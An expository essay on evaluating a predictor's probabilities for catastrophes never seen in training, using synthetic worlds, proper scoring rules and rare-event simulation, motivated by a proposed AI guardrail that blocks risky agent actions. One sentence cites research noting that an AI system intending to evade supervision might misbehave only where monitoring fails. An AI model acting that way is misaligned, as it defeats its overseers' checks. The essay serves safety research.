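# Scoring probabilities of catastrophes a model never saw in training: reference answers and scoring rules

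## What is being tested, and why are synthetic worlds needed to test it?

We can check a forecaster's probabilities for common events by comparing them with what happens. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on roughly 30 of them. We can't check probabilities this way for catastrophes that have never happened. An experimenter can still test a forecasting model on them by building synthetic worlds, which are simulations with known rules, and keeping one causal route to catastrophe out of the model's training data. The experimenter then asks the model how likely that catastrophe is and compares its estimate with a reference answer calculated from the simulation.

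Much of the interest in such a test comes from a proposal in AI safety that depends on probabilities of this kind.

### The predictor and its guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions about them without having goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that an action does harm. A network trained in the ordinary way may rely on either theory, so it could be confident that the action is safe. Averaging is meant to make the system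 safer by keeping the possibility of harm in the answer, here at half weight.

One planned use of the predictor is as a guardrail around other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action leads to harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the guardrail would be the system's first use and that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

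*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor's target as the posterior, together with the probabilities that follow from it. A prior gives each possible world a weight before any data come in, and the posterior gives the weights after a fixed set of observations. The paper distinguishes this target from the true distribution that produced the data, which nobody knows, and requires a training objective that is zero only at the posterior.

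Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of an event with probability q are the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q). On this scale, the same rise in probability counts for much more when the probability starts near zero. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 6.9 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 50.1%, which is about as large in percentage points, adds 0.004.

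The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, where danger is measured using the posterior itself. The theorem does not establish that the posterior adequately captures the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account of the paper, likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from the argument. A predictor could therefore match its target perfectly and still let through an action whose danger was not evident from its data.

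### Why the historical record cannot check the answer

If a type of chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion each year, the probability of 100 years without one is about 0.90. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the probability is 0.9999. A clean 100-year record therefore barely helps to tell the two cases apart, yet a guardrail with a threshold between those two chances would block the plant's operation in the first case and allow it in the second.

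More years of data would help with a hazard that was present all along, but not with one that requires a condition missing from the record, such as a storm at a plant that has only had fair weather. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 proposal that the likelihood of catastrophe from advanced AI is very hard to ascertain. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes a related difficulty, which is that an AI system that intends to evade supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail, and a benchmark with a small sample will miss them. Researchers in that setting at least have the system available to test and can look for a better method than random sampling, whereas nobody can rerun history.

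When a guardrail blocks an action, no one learns what the action would have done, so some of the evidence about the guardrail's accuracy is also lost. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in causal machine learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates the effects of interventions. They argue that synthetic tests cannot replace real data but are the only reliable source of true answers about actions nobody took, because the outcomes of those actions cannot be observed.

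Researchers can check whether a model's account of a rare event is internally consistent. In *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026), for example, they asked language models for a realistic chain of events by which an imaginary person in the United States became homeless. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that each event brought about the next. The answers for the four links were roughly 55%, 80%, 5% and 20%. The 5% revealed a weak step, because nothing in the description of the third event would explain the fourth. This kind of check can catch bad stories, but a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The paper cautions that a high score does not show that the causal links are real or that the probabilities match the true ones.

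### How the test works

The experimenter starts with a world generator, a program that draws synthetic worlds, with their rules and rates, from a distribution the experimenter knows. A run is one simulated history within one world. For example, a generator might draw chemical plants, each with a main pump and a backup pump. In 2 of every 100 plants, the two pumps share a power line, and 5% of runs with a storm in those plants end in an explosion. In the other 98 plants, a storm never causes an explosion.

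Next the experimenter picks a held-out pathway, a causal route to catastrophe that can operate in the test worlds but never produced a catastrophe in the training data. Here, a storm knocks out the shared line, and both pumps fail, causing an explosion. The experimenter can hold out this pathway simply by including no storms in the training data. In fair weather the wiring doesn't affect anything recorded in the data, so plants with a shared line look the same as plants without one.

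The model trains on these fair-weather runs and is then asked for the probability that a run ends in an explosion if a storm hits this plant. The model's answer is q, and the reference answer is p. Because the experimenter wrote the rules, they can calculate p from them or estimate it by simulating many storm runs. Repeating this over many plants, and with other kinds of worlds and pathways, shows how far the model's answers tend to be from the reference answers.

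Existing tools supply several of the parts. With CausalProfiler, the user specifies a class of causal models, a class of questions and an amount of data. The program draws a causal graph, assigns each variable a mechanism and random noise, generates data, and finds the true answer to each question by intervening in the simulated world. Panayiotou and colleagues prefer this to testing on a few hand-built worlds, because a method can look better than it is when those worlds happen to share its assumptions. They also prove that every world in the specified class has some chance of being drawn if the mechanisms are expressive enough. But that chance may be tiny, which matters if the dangerous worlds are among the unlikely ones.

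*ReplaySCM* (2026), a benchmark in which a model must work out a hidden causal mechanism, comes closer to holding something out. The model sees the results of some interventions, and eight further simulated settings, with interventions withheld from the prompt, are used only for evaluation. The construction process also searches for shortcuts, formulas that fit the training data but differ from the real mechanism, and adds data that rule them out. A test on unseen catastrophes, by contrast, must deliberately leave both kinds of wiring compatible with the data, which is why it asks for a probability instead of a mechanism.

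An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), tested guardrails in a synthetic world. An agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on ten hidden bits, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Each guardrail blocked actions whose probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. One averaged that probability over all 1,024 settings of the bits, weighted by the posterior. Another used the true probability, which is possible only in a simulation. Over 10,000 episodes, both kept deaths at or near zero when the threshold was low enough. With higher thresholds, the agent died frequently under the averaging guardrail and generally collected less reward than under the one that used the true probability. Even with true probabilities, a high threshold is unsafe, because 25 actions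 in a row at a 10% risk each carry a 93% chance of an explosion. The experiment did not test a held-out pathway, because the guardrails had the explosion rule built in and every reward the agent saw was evidence about the danger.

In an invented world, a model also cannot simply recall the answer from something it has read. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, paired worlds that obey well-known laws with twins whose laws differ slightly. The study graded each law a model reported on its predictions and on whether it matched the mechanism that generated the data. Only 22 of 60 planned trials had grades at the time of writing. Among them, six answers predicted successfully with the wrong mechanism, and three had the right mechanism but predicted badly. In the trials on drag, all five answers passed on prediction, but only one recovered the mechanism. The sample is too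 small to estimate how common this is, but it shows that a model can forecast ordinary runs well without understanding the mechanism, which it needs to forecast what happens in a storm.

### Prior, posterior and scoring rules

Someone who knows how the generator works, but has seen no data, should give a weight of 0.02 to "this plant has a shared line" and 0.98 to "it does not". Those weights are the prior. To get the posterior, multiply each weight by the probability of the observed data if that possibility were true, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1. In symbols, for a possible world w and data D,

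P(w | D) ∝ P(w) · P(D | w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the data did include one storm run at this plant, and it ended without an explosion. The weight for a shared line becomes 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, against 0.98 × 1 for the alternative, so the probability of a shared line after rescaling is about 1.9%. A single explosion in a storm would have raised it to 100%. Fair-weather runs are equally probable under both kinds of wiring, so any number of them alone would leave it at 2%.

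A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. Write o = 1 if the explosion happens and o = 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (q − o)², where lower is better.
- Log score: ln q if the explosion happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, where higher is better. Its negative serves as a loss.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. A penalty equal to the distance between q and o is not proper. If a forecaster believes the risk is 5%, its expected penalty under that rule is 0.05(1 − q) + 0.95q = 0.05 + 0.9q, which is lowest at q = 0, so it does best by reporting zero risk. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.05(1 − q)² + 0.95q², which is lowest at q = 0.05.

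Each proper scoring rule comes with a divergence: the expected loss from answering q when the reference answer is p, beyond what answering p itself would have cost. For the Brier score, the expected loss works out as

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is there whatever the model answers, so the divergence is (p − q)². For the log score it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

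known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Scoring a model's probability q requires an outcome, and when catastrophes are rare, nearly every outcome is "no explosion". In a synthetic world the experimenter can know the reference probability p, and so can grade q by the divergence between p and q without waiting for a disaster. The experimenter still has to decide whether p should be the true frequency or the Bayes-optimal probability. For any particular plant, the true frequency of explosions in storm runs is either 5% or zero. The Bayes-optimal probability is the average of the true frequencies of all possible plants, weighted by the posterior, which is one in a thousand.

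## How do the simulator's true frequency and the Bayes-optimal probability differ?

No plant in the running example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding in a storm, although that is the Bayes-optimal probability for all of them. It is an average over the two kinds of wiring:

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.001.

The true frequency depends only on the plant's rules. The Bayes-optimal probability also depends on the prior and the training data, so new evidence can change it even if the plant stays the same.

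If the training data included storm runs, the Bayes-optimal probability would move toward the simulator's true frequency. After 100 storms without an explosion, for example, the Bayes-optimal probability for a plant would fall to about 0.000006. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proved a limit on the total error in this kind of learning. If a forecaster gives the Bayes-optimal probability for each new observation, the expected squared differences from the true probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. Here w is the prior weight of the world that produces the data, so a weight of 0.02 gives a limit of about 3.9.

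That limit covers only predictions about observations that actually arrive, so it promises nothing about storms when the training data contain none.

### A clue in the training data

A model can sometimes guess a held-out pathway from clues in its training data. Suppose the fair-weather records also include the speed of each pump, and in some plants both pumps occasionally slow down at the same moment. This happens in half of the plants with a shared line, when the line's voltage dips, and in 5% of the others by coincidence. The clue is therefore ten times as likely to appear in a plant with a shared line.

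Out of 1,000 plants, 20 have a shared line, and 10 of those show the clue. Of the other 980 plants, 49 show it. So 10 of the 59 plants with the clue have a shared line, or about 17%, and the Bayes-optimal probability of an explosion in a storm is 0.17 × 0.05, or about 0.0085. For a plant without the clue, the probability of a shared line falls to about 1.1%, and the Bayes-optimal probability of an explosion falls to about 0.0005. The simulator's true frequency is still 0.05 for plants with a shared line and zero for plants without one.

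Something rare often remains improbable even after strong evidence for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example with the same tenfold ratio, in which 0.1% of people have a disease and a positive test raises a person's probability of having it to only about 1%. The clue is still useful, because a guardrail with a threshold of 0.005 would stop the 59 suspicious plants from operating in storms and catch half of the dangerous ones, without anyone having seen an explosion.

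To reach 0.0085, a model has to work out that pumps that slow together may share a line, and that a storm can knock out that line. The plant's records are evidence only about the wiring. Information about what storms do has to come from the prior, which in this example is the experimenter's generator.

### Why the posterior mean is the best answer

Suppose an experimenter scores a model against the true frequency p, which the model cannot know. Under any proper scoring rule, the model minimizes its expected divergence by answering with the posterior mean of p, which is the Bayes-optimal probability m.

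The proof is short. In a plant with true frequency p, the expected loss from answering q is

L(p, q) = p × (loss if an explosion happens) + (1 − p) × (loss if none happens).

The two losses depend on q but not on p, so L is linear in p. Averaging L over the posterior therefore replaces p with its mean m, which gives L(m, q). Because the rule is proper, L(m, q) is lowest at q = m.

The divergence, D(p, q), is L(p, q) − L(p, p). The subtracted term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best answer is the same. Writing E for the average over the posterior and rearranging gives

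E[D(p, q)] = D(m, q) + (L(m, m) − E[L(p, p)]).

The term D(m, q) is the extra loss from giving an answer other than the Bayes-optimal probability. No answer can reduce the rest of the loss, because it comes from not knowing which plant this is.

For the Brier score, L(p, p) is p(1 − p), and the floor works out as the posterior variance of p:

E[(p − q)²] = (q − m)² + Var(p).

Without the clue, the variance is 0.02 × 0.05² − 0.001² = 0.000049.

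For the log score, L(p, p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is even to someone who knows p. The floor is then the mutual information between the outcome and the world, meaning how much one storm run would reveal, on average, about the wiring:

E[KL(p, q)] = KL(m, q) + I(outcome; world),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the clue, the information is about 0.0039 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Learning the wiring for certain would be worth about 0.098 nats, so a single storm run would supply only about 4% of that.

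John Aitchison published the result for the log score in 1975. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, derive it by splitting the expected divergence into these same two terms. The general version concerns Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the vertical gap at p between a convex curve and its tangent at q. Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, proved that the mean minimises the expected divergence for any convex curve. Neyman explains that this covers every proper scoring rule because each rule has a convex curve of expected scores, and its divergence is the Bregman divergence of that curve.

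Neyman also interprets the divergence as the value of information, so the floor is how much a forecaster who answers m would improve their score, on average, by learning how the plant is wired.

The result depends on how we measure distance. In *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005), Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the mean is always the best answer under some loss, that loss must be a Bregman divergence. In *Predictive variational inference* (2026), Lai, Linero and Yao warn that even with a correct model, the posterior prediction is typically not optimal under other divergences that practitioners may care about.

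Suppose the experimenter grades answers about the plants by the absolute difference between p and q. Always answering 0 then has an average error of 0.001, while the Bayes-optimal answer has an average error of 0.00196. Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that it runs from q to p, penalizes the Bayes-optimal answer even more, because any answer above zero then has an infinite loss in 98 of every 100 plants. Either measure may look reasonable, but both give a better score to a model that always answers 0 than to one that gives the Bayes-optimal probability.

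### When the two references rank models alike

The floor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The table gives the Brier divergence, in millionths, for five ways of answering when there is no clue. The model in the last row samples a wiring from the posterior and answers as if that wiring were the true one.

| Answer | In a plant with separate lines | In a plant with a shared line | Average against the true frequency | Average against the Bayes-optimal probability |
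|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 |
| Always 0.001 | 1 | 2,401 | 49 | 0 |
| Always 0.002 | 4 | 2,304 | 50 | 1 |
| Always 0.05 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,401 |
| 0.05 with probability 2%, otherwise 0 | 50 | 2,450 | 98 | 49 |

The last two columns differ by 49 in every row, so they put the models in the same order.

The random guesser gives the right answer on average but does about twice as badly as the model that always answers 0.001. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of transformers learning to predict cellular automata, also distinguishes sampling from optimal prediction. If the Bayes-optimal probabilities of two outcomes are 0.9 and 0.1, a guess drawn with those probabilities is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always naming the more likely outcome.

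Researchers at DeepMind have used both references. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) measured a model's divergence from the posterior prediction, which they treat as the result of perfect inference. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured it from the true probabilities in randomly generated classification problems. In both papers, they note that their measure differs from ordinary log loss on outcomes only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. Scoring against outcomes, true frequencies or Bayes-optimal probabilities should therefore give the same ranking of models, given enough problems drawn from the prior.

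Adding outcomes to the running example gives one more term. If the experimenter scores answers against what happens in single storm runs, the expected Brier score is

0.00095 + 0.000049 + (q − m)².

The 0.00095 comes from chance within a run, since even a plant with a known 5% risk may or may not explode. The 0.000049 comes from not knowing the wiring, and the rest is the model's error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) makes a similar split for the log loss of neural networks trained on synthetic data. Its "context error" is the part that remains even with exact Bayesian inference because the data are finite, and its "amortization error" is the network's distance from the exact answer.

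These networks are an application of the same identity. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) drew many datasets from a prior, hid some of the outcomes and trained a network to predict them under log loss. The expected loss equals the network's divergence from the posterior prediction plus a constant, so training pushed the network towards that prediction even though it was never given as a target. They checked this on Gaussian processes, a family of random functions for which the exact posterior prediction can be computed, and the network came very close to it.

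The references agree on the question the experimenter asks, but a single question can fail to reveal a model's mistake. A model might answer 0.001 because it wrongly assigns every plant a 0.1% risk. For a single storm run, this answer equals the Bayes-optimal probability, so comparing it with either reference can't reveal the mistake. A question about the probability that two storm runs at the same plant both end in an explosion would reveal it. The model would answer 0.000001, while the Bayes-optimal probability is 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005, which is 50 times higher.

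This kind of difference occurs in practice. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods on their testbed, and the methods' divergences ranged from 0.122 to 0.130 when predicting one label at a time and from 0.947 to 1.375 when predicting ten labels jointly.

### Where they part

The two references can easily disagree in a single plant. Always answering 0 matches the true frequency in 98 of 100 plants, while the Bayes-optimal answer is slightly wrong in those 98 and badly wrong in the other two. An experimenter who tested one plant and scored against its true frequency would most likely conclude that a model that ignores the danger forecasts better than a Bayes-optimal one.

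Hutter shows that, under squared or Kullback–Leibler divergence, no predictor does at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one in every possible world and strictly better in one. A predictor tailored to one world can easily beat it there, but will do worse in another. For example, always answering 0 lowers the squared error by 0.000001 in each plant with separate lines but raises it by 0.000099 in each plant with a shared line. Weighted by how common each kind of plant is, the increase is about twice the decrease.

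When the experimenter scores against the simulator's true frequency, a small sample can hide the penalty for always answering 0. Under the Brier score, always answering 0 beats always answering 0.001 whenever fewer than 1 in 100 of the sampled plants have a shared line. In a sample of 100 plants, there is a 13% chance that none do, and a further 27% chance that exactly one does, which gives a tie. The log score also favors 0 until a shared line turns up, and then the loss from answering 0 becomes infinite. If the experimenter scores against the Bayes-optimal probability instead, the model that answers 0.001 scores better from the first plant. The number of worlds a test needs therefore depends heavily on which reference it uses.

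Even in a large sample, the true frequency and the Bayes-optimal probability can rank models differently if the test worlds come from a different distribution than the one used to compute the Bayes-optimal probability. Suppose the experimenter wants more dangerous cases and builds a test in which 20 of every 100 plants have a shared line, but still uses 0.001 as the Bayes-optimal probability. The average true frequency in the test is now 0.01. A model that always answers 0.01 then scores better than one that always answers 0.001, by 0.000081 on average, when the reference is the true frequency, and worse by the same amount when the reference is 0.001.

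Recalculating the Bayes-optimal probability with the new proportion gives 0.01, so the reference answers match again. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that, under log loss, the best predictor for a new distribution of tasks is the posterior prediction under that distribution. Whether it is fair to expect a model to have the new prior is a separate question.

The references also differ when a model has evidence that the experimenter left out of the calculation. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that the posterior prediction is the best available to models that learn about the world only through the training data. Suppose the records include the pump speeds, but the experimenter overlooks them and keeps 0.001 as the reference. A model that uses the speeds correctly then has an average Brier divergence of 0.0000455 from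 the true frequency, below the supposed floor of 0.000049. Measured against 0.001, the same answers look like errors averaging 0.0000035. If a model stays below the floor over many worlds, the experimenter should look for evidence they missed.

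## What speaks for scoring against the true frequency?

Experimenters can calculate the true frequency without listing the model's evidence or agreeing on a prior. An experimenter who overlooks the pump speeds gets the Bayes-optimal probability wrong but can still get the true frequency right. Two experimenters who disagree about how common shared lines are will still agree that storms cause an explosion in 5% of runs at one plant and in none at another.

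The true frequency is also the risk that a guardrail's users face. Suppose the predictor answers 0.001, the guardrail's threshold is 0.005, and a plant with a shared line therefore operates through 20 storms. With a true frequency of 0.05 per storm, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing the answer with the true frequency shows how wrong it was for the people at that plant, even though it was the Bayes-optimal answer given the predictor's data. If even the best predictor has a large error of this kind, improving the predictor won't help, and the operators need more evidence, for example from an inspection of the wiring.

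### Priors, good and bad

Averaging the results does bring back a prior, because someone has to choose how many plants of each kind to include. But the experimenter can report the error for each kind of plant, and readers can then apply their own weights without recalculating a reference answer. For example, a model that always answers 0.01 has a Brier divergence of 100 millionths at plants with separate lines and 1,600 millionths at plants with a shared line. For a model that always answers 0.001, the divergences are 1 and 2,401 millionths. A reader who thinks 2% of plants have a shared line will prefer the model that answers 0.001, and a reader who thinks 20% do will prefer the model that answers 0.01.

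Scoring against the true frequency also reveals a bad prior. Suppose a model gives a shared line a prior weight of only 1 in 100,000 and answers 0.0000005, which is 2,000 times too low. If the model reasons correctly from that prior, an experimenter who calculated the reference answer from the same prior would give it a perfect score. Against the true frequencies, its average Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.0105, compared with 0.0039 for a model that answers 0.001. Scoring against the Bayes-optimal probability would also reveal the bad prior, but only if the experimenter calculated that probability from a better prior.

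In a complicated world, the experimenter may be unable to calculate the Bayes-optimal probability, because doing so requires weighing every set of rules that could have produced the training data. Calculating the true frequency requires only the rules of that world.

### Do chances play the role of truth?

Philosophers have debated a version of this argument. A belief succeeds if it is true, but it's less clear what success means for a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Chance, Credence and Circles* (Cariani, 2016) describes the philosopher Alan Hájek's suggestion that objective chances vindicate credences. An objective chance is a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, like the 5% chance of an explosion at a plant with a shared line. On this view, a credence of 0.05 in an explosion there is exactly right, even if the next storm passes harmlessly.

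*Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle* (Pettigrew 2012) turns the idea into a formal argument. It adapts James Joyce's proof about the distance between credences and the truth, replacing truth values with objective chances. David Lewis's Principal Principle says roughly that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should be the same. If someone's credences violate a version of this principle or the laws of probability, there are other credences that obey both and are closer to every possible set of chances. In Cariani's example, Steph is certain that Diana has a 40% chance of making a basketball shot but is 90% confident that she will make it. Steph's credences are flawed whether or not the shot goes in.

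Unlike Steph, a model asked about a plant doesn't have the exact chance. It has only the information that the chance is either 0 or 0.05. An answer of 0.08 is bad, since 0.05 is closer to both possible chances. But answers from 0 to 0.05 can't be ruled out this way, because moving closer to one possible chance means moving away from the other. To choose between 0.001 and 0.04, the model has to weight the two possibilities.

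When the chance is unknown, Jenann Ismael's rule, restated in *In Defense of IP*, is to use a weighted mixture of the possible chances. *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) likewise formulates the Principal Principle as requiring that a credence equal one's expectation of the chance. With posterior weights, this mixture is the Bayes-optimal probability, but it need not equal any chance that the forecaster considers possible. *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* (Hájek and Lin 2017) describes someone who gives probability 0.7 to the chance of rain being 1 and 0.3 to its being 0. That person has a credence of 0.7 in rain but is sure that the chance of rain isn't 0.7.

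The philosophical argument therefore supports using the true frequency as a yardstick, but it doesn't make a forecaster irrational for missing a frequency it couldn't have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a proposal by Levinstein that deferring to the chances means expecting them to score better than your own credences, unless you are certain that the two match. At the plants, a Bayes-optimal forecaster does expect the true frequency to score better, and it trails that frequency by 0.000049 on average under the Brier score.

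Pettigrew soon went back to measuring closeness to the truth, in *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* (2013). Cariani reports that he did so because, on virtually every theory of chance, chances are "information-losing summaries of the truths". Someone who cares only about accuracy has no obvious reason to aim at a summary. This objection matters less to an experimenter, who isn't trying to settle what makes a credence valuable. Scoring against the true frequency gives the same expected ranking of models as scoring against single outcomes, with less noise.

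A simulator's true frequencies depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose the 5% comes from the one storm in 20 that is strong enough to knock out a shared line. If the question states the storm's strength, the true frequency at that plant is 1 for strong storms and 0 for the rest. An ordinary simulation becomes fully predictable if the experimenter fixes the number that starts its random draws. The experimenter therefore has to settle the exact question before calculating the answer, and give the model the same description of the storm used in that calculation.

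### Luck in a single world

The main objection to scoring against the true frequency is that it penalizes a model for lacking information it could not have had and rewards lucky guesses. At a plant with a shared line, a model that answers 0.05 to everything gets a perfect score, while a model that reasons correctly from fair-weather data gets a bad one, even though neither had evidence that this plant was dangerous.

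The reply is that the luck averages out over many worlds. The reckless model is exactly right at 2 plants in 100 but badly wrong at the other 98, and its average Brier divergence is 50 times that of the careful model. The penalty for ignorance remains, but it is the same minimum for all models with the same data, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

I find this reply convincing for ranking models, provided the experimenter averages over many worlds. Many runs of one world, such as simulating a single plant 100 million times, would give a very precise true frequency but leave the score just as dependent on luck. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to grade a single answer, such as a regulator investigating one explosion. The regulator could use the true frequency to check whether the answer was accurate, but not whether it was reasonable.

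### How to calculate a tiny frequency

For the plants in the running example, the experimenter can get the true frequency directly from the rules. In a larger simulator with many interacting parts, they usually have to estimate it.

The simplest method is brute force, which means simulating N runs and counting the catastrophes. The share of runs that end in catastrophe has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error,

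√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Estimating a frequency of 5% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs. The same precision takes 100 million runs for a frequency of one in a million and 100 billion for one in a billion. At one second per run, 100 million runs would take one processor more than three years. Brute-force sampling is still practical when each run takes little compute, and researchers have used it to get reference frequencies for rare outputs of small language models.

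Importance sampling changes the simulator so that catastrophes happen more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose an explosion requires three independent failures, each with a 1% chance, so that p is one in a million. If the experimenter raises each chance to 50%, one run in eight ends in an explosion. Each explosion then counts for only (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, which is its probability in the original simulator divided by its probability in the altered one. One-eighth of 0.000008 is one in a million, which matches p. Getting the error down to 10% now takes about 700 runs.

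The altered simulator may undersample one route to catastrophe. If the plant can also explode because of a faulty valve, and the experimenter's changes make that fault rarer, a few runs with very large weights will account for much of the true frequency. A sample that misses those runs will give an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

Multilevel splitting leaves the simulator's rules unchanged and uses more computation on the runs that come closest to catastrophe. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the steps. The experimenter chooses a measure of progress towards the catastrophe, such as the pressure in a reactor, and a series of levels. They simulate a batch of runs and save the full state of each run that reaches the next level. Then they start a new batch from those saved states, and repeat until some runs reach the catastrophe.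 They estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying together the share of runs in each batch that reached the next level.

Suppose there are six levels and a tenth of the runs at each level get through it. The product is one in a million, but the experimenter only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. If the batches were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 partial runs in total, would give an error of about 10%.

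The experimenter can also let the runs themselves determine the levels. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this adaptive version, which typically keeps a fixed fraction of the most advanced runs at each step. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, worked out what it costs. The cheapest choice is to discard only the least advanced run each time and replace it with one that gets further. With n runs in play, each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n. When n is large, a relative error of ε takes about

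((ln p)² − ln p)/ε²

draws, ignoring the cost of sorting the runs. For one in a million and an error of 10%, that is about 20,500 draws instead of 100 million. This is a best case. It assumes that the experimenter can draw fresh, independent runs that are already past a given level, which Bréhier and colleagues call a severe limitation in practice.

Splitting works well only with a good measure of progress. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. A storm that cuts power to both pumps at once may take a plant from normal operation to the verge of an explosion in a single step, with no intermediate level at which to save the simulation's state. The experimenter has an advantage over an engineer studying a real plant, because the experimenter knows the held-out pathway and can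 build the levels around it.

Neither method has to be very precise if its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. The expected loss is linear in p, so random errors in p cancel out over many worlds and leave the ranking of models unchanged. Bréhier and colleagues proved that adaptive splitting is unbiased in their idealized setting, no matter how many runs it replaces at a time.

### The Neural Testbed

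DeepMind's Neural Testbed, from 2021, scores methods against true probabilities. Each of its worlds is a neural network with random weights that takes two numbers and gives the probabilities of two labels. Osband and colleagues drew a world, generated between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples from it, trained a method on them and had it predict new labels. They repeated this for ten worlds at each size of training set and at each of three levels of noise. They scored the method by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from what they call the prescient prediction, the one that someone who knew the random network would make.

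They scored each method on single labels and on the joint probability of ten labels for ten different inputs. Lower is better.

| Method | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
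| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The last three methods do much better than the others only on ten labels. The two ensembles differ only in that one adds a fixed random function to each network. Adding the function barely changes the score on single labels but cuts the joint divergence by a quarter.

To see how this can happen, suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has checked which. The right probability of heads on one flip is 50% for both coins, but the probability of two heads in two flips is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the trick coin. This difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips. They should flip the trick coin once, then keep using it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. That gives about 75 heads on average, compared with 50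 from the fair coin alone. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same problem in conventional networks, whose single predictions don't distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data.

A joint probability also measures how well a method would learn from new labels. The probability of ten labels is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A method that treats the labels as unrelated learns nothing from the earlier ones, so its expected divergence on ten labels is ten times its divergence on one. The single network's divergence grows by close to that factor. Langevin sampling does better because it uses each label as evidence about the next.

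Osband and colleagues then used six of the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, leaving out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. Over 50,000 choices, methods with better joint predictions lost much less reward, while scores on single predictions did not correlate significantly with the losses. The results for joint predictions also stayed similar when the researchers changed the size of the random networks and the functions inside them. The results for single predictions were less stable, and some changes reversed the pattern.

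This work has since had practical uses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), Osband, Asghari and colleagues added a small network to the language model BERT to estimate which of its uncertainties more data could resolve. By training first on the examples with such uncertainty, they matched the performance of ordinary training while using half the data. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses joint predictions to choose batches of molecules.

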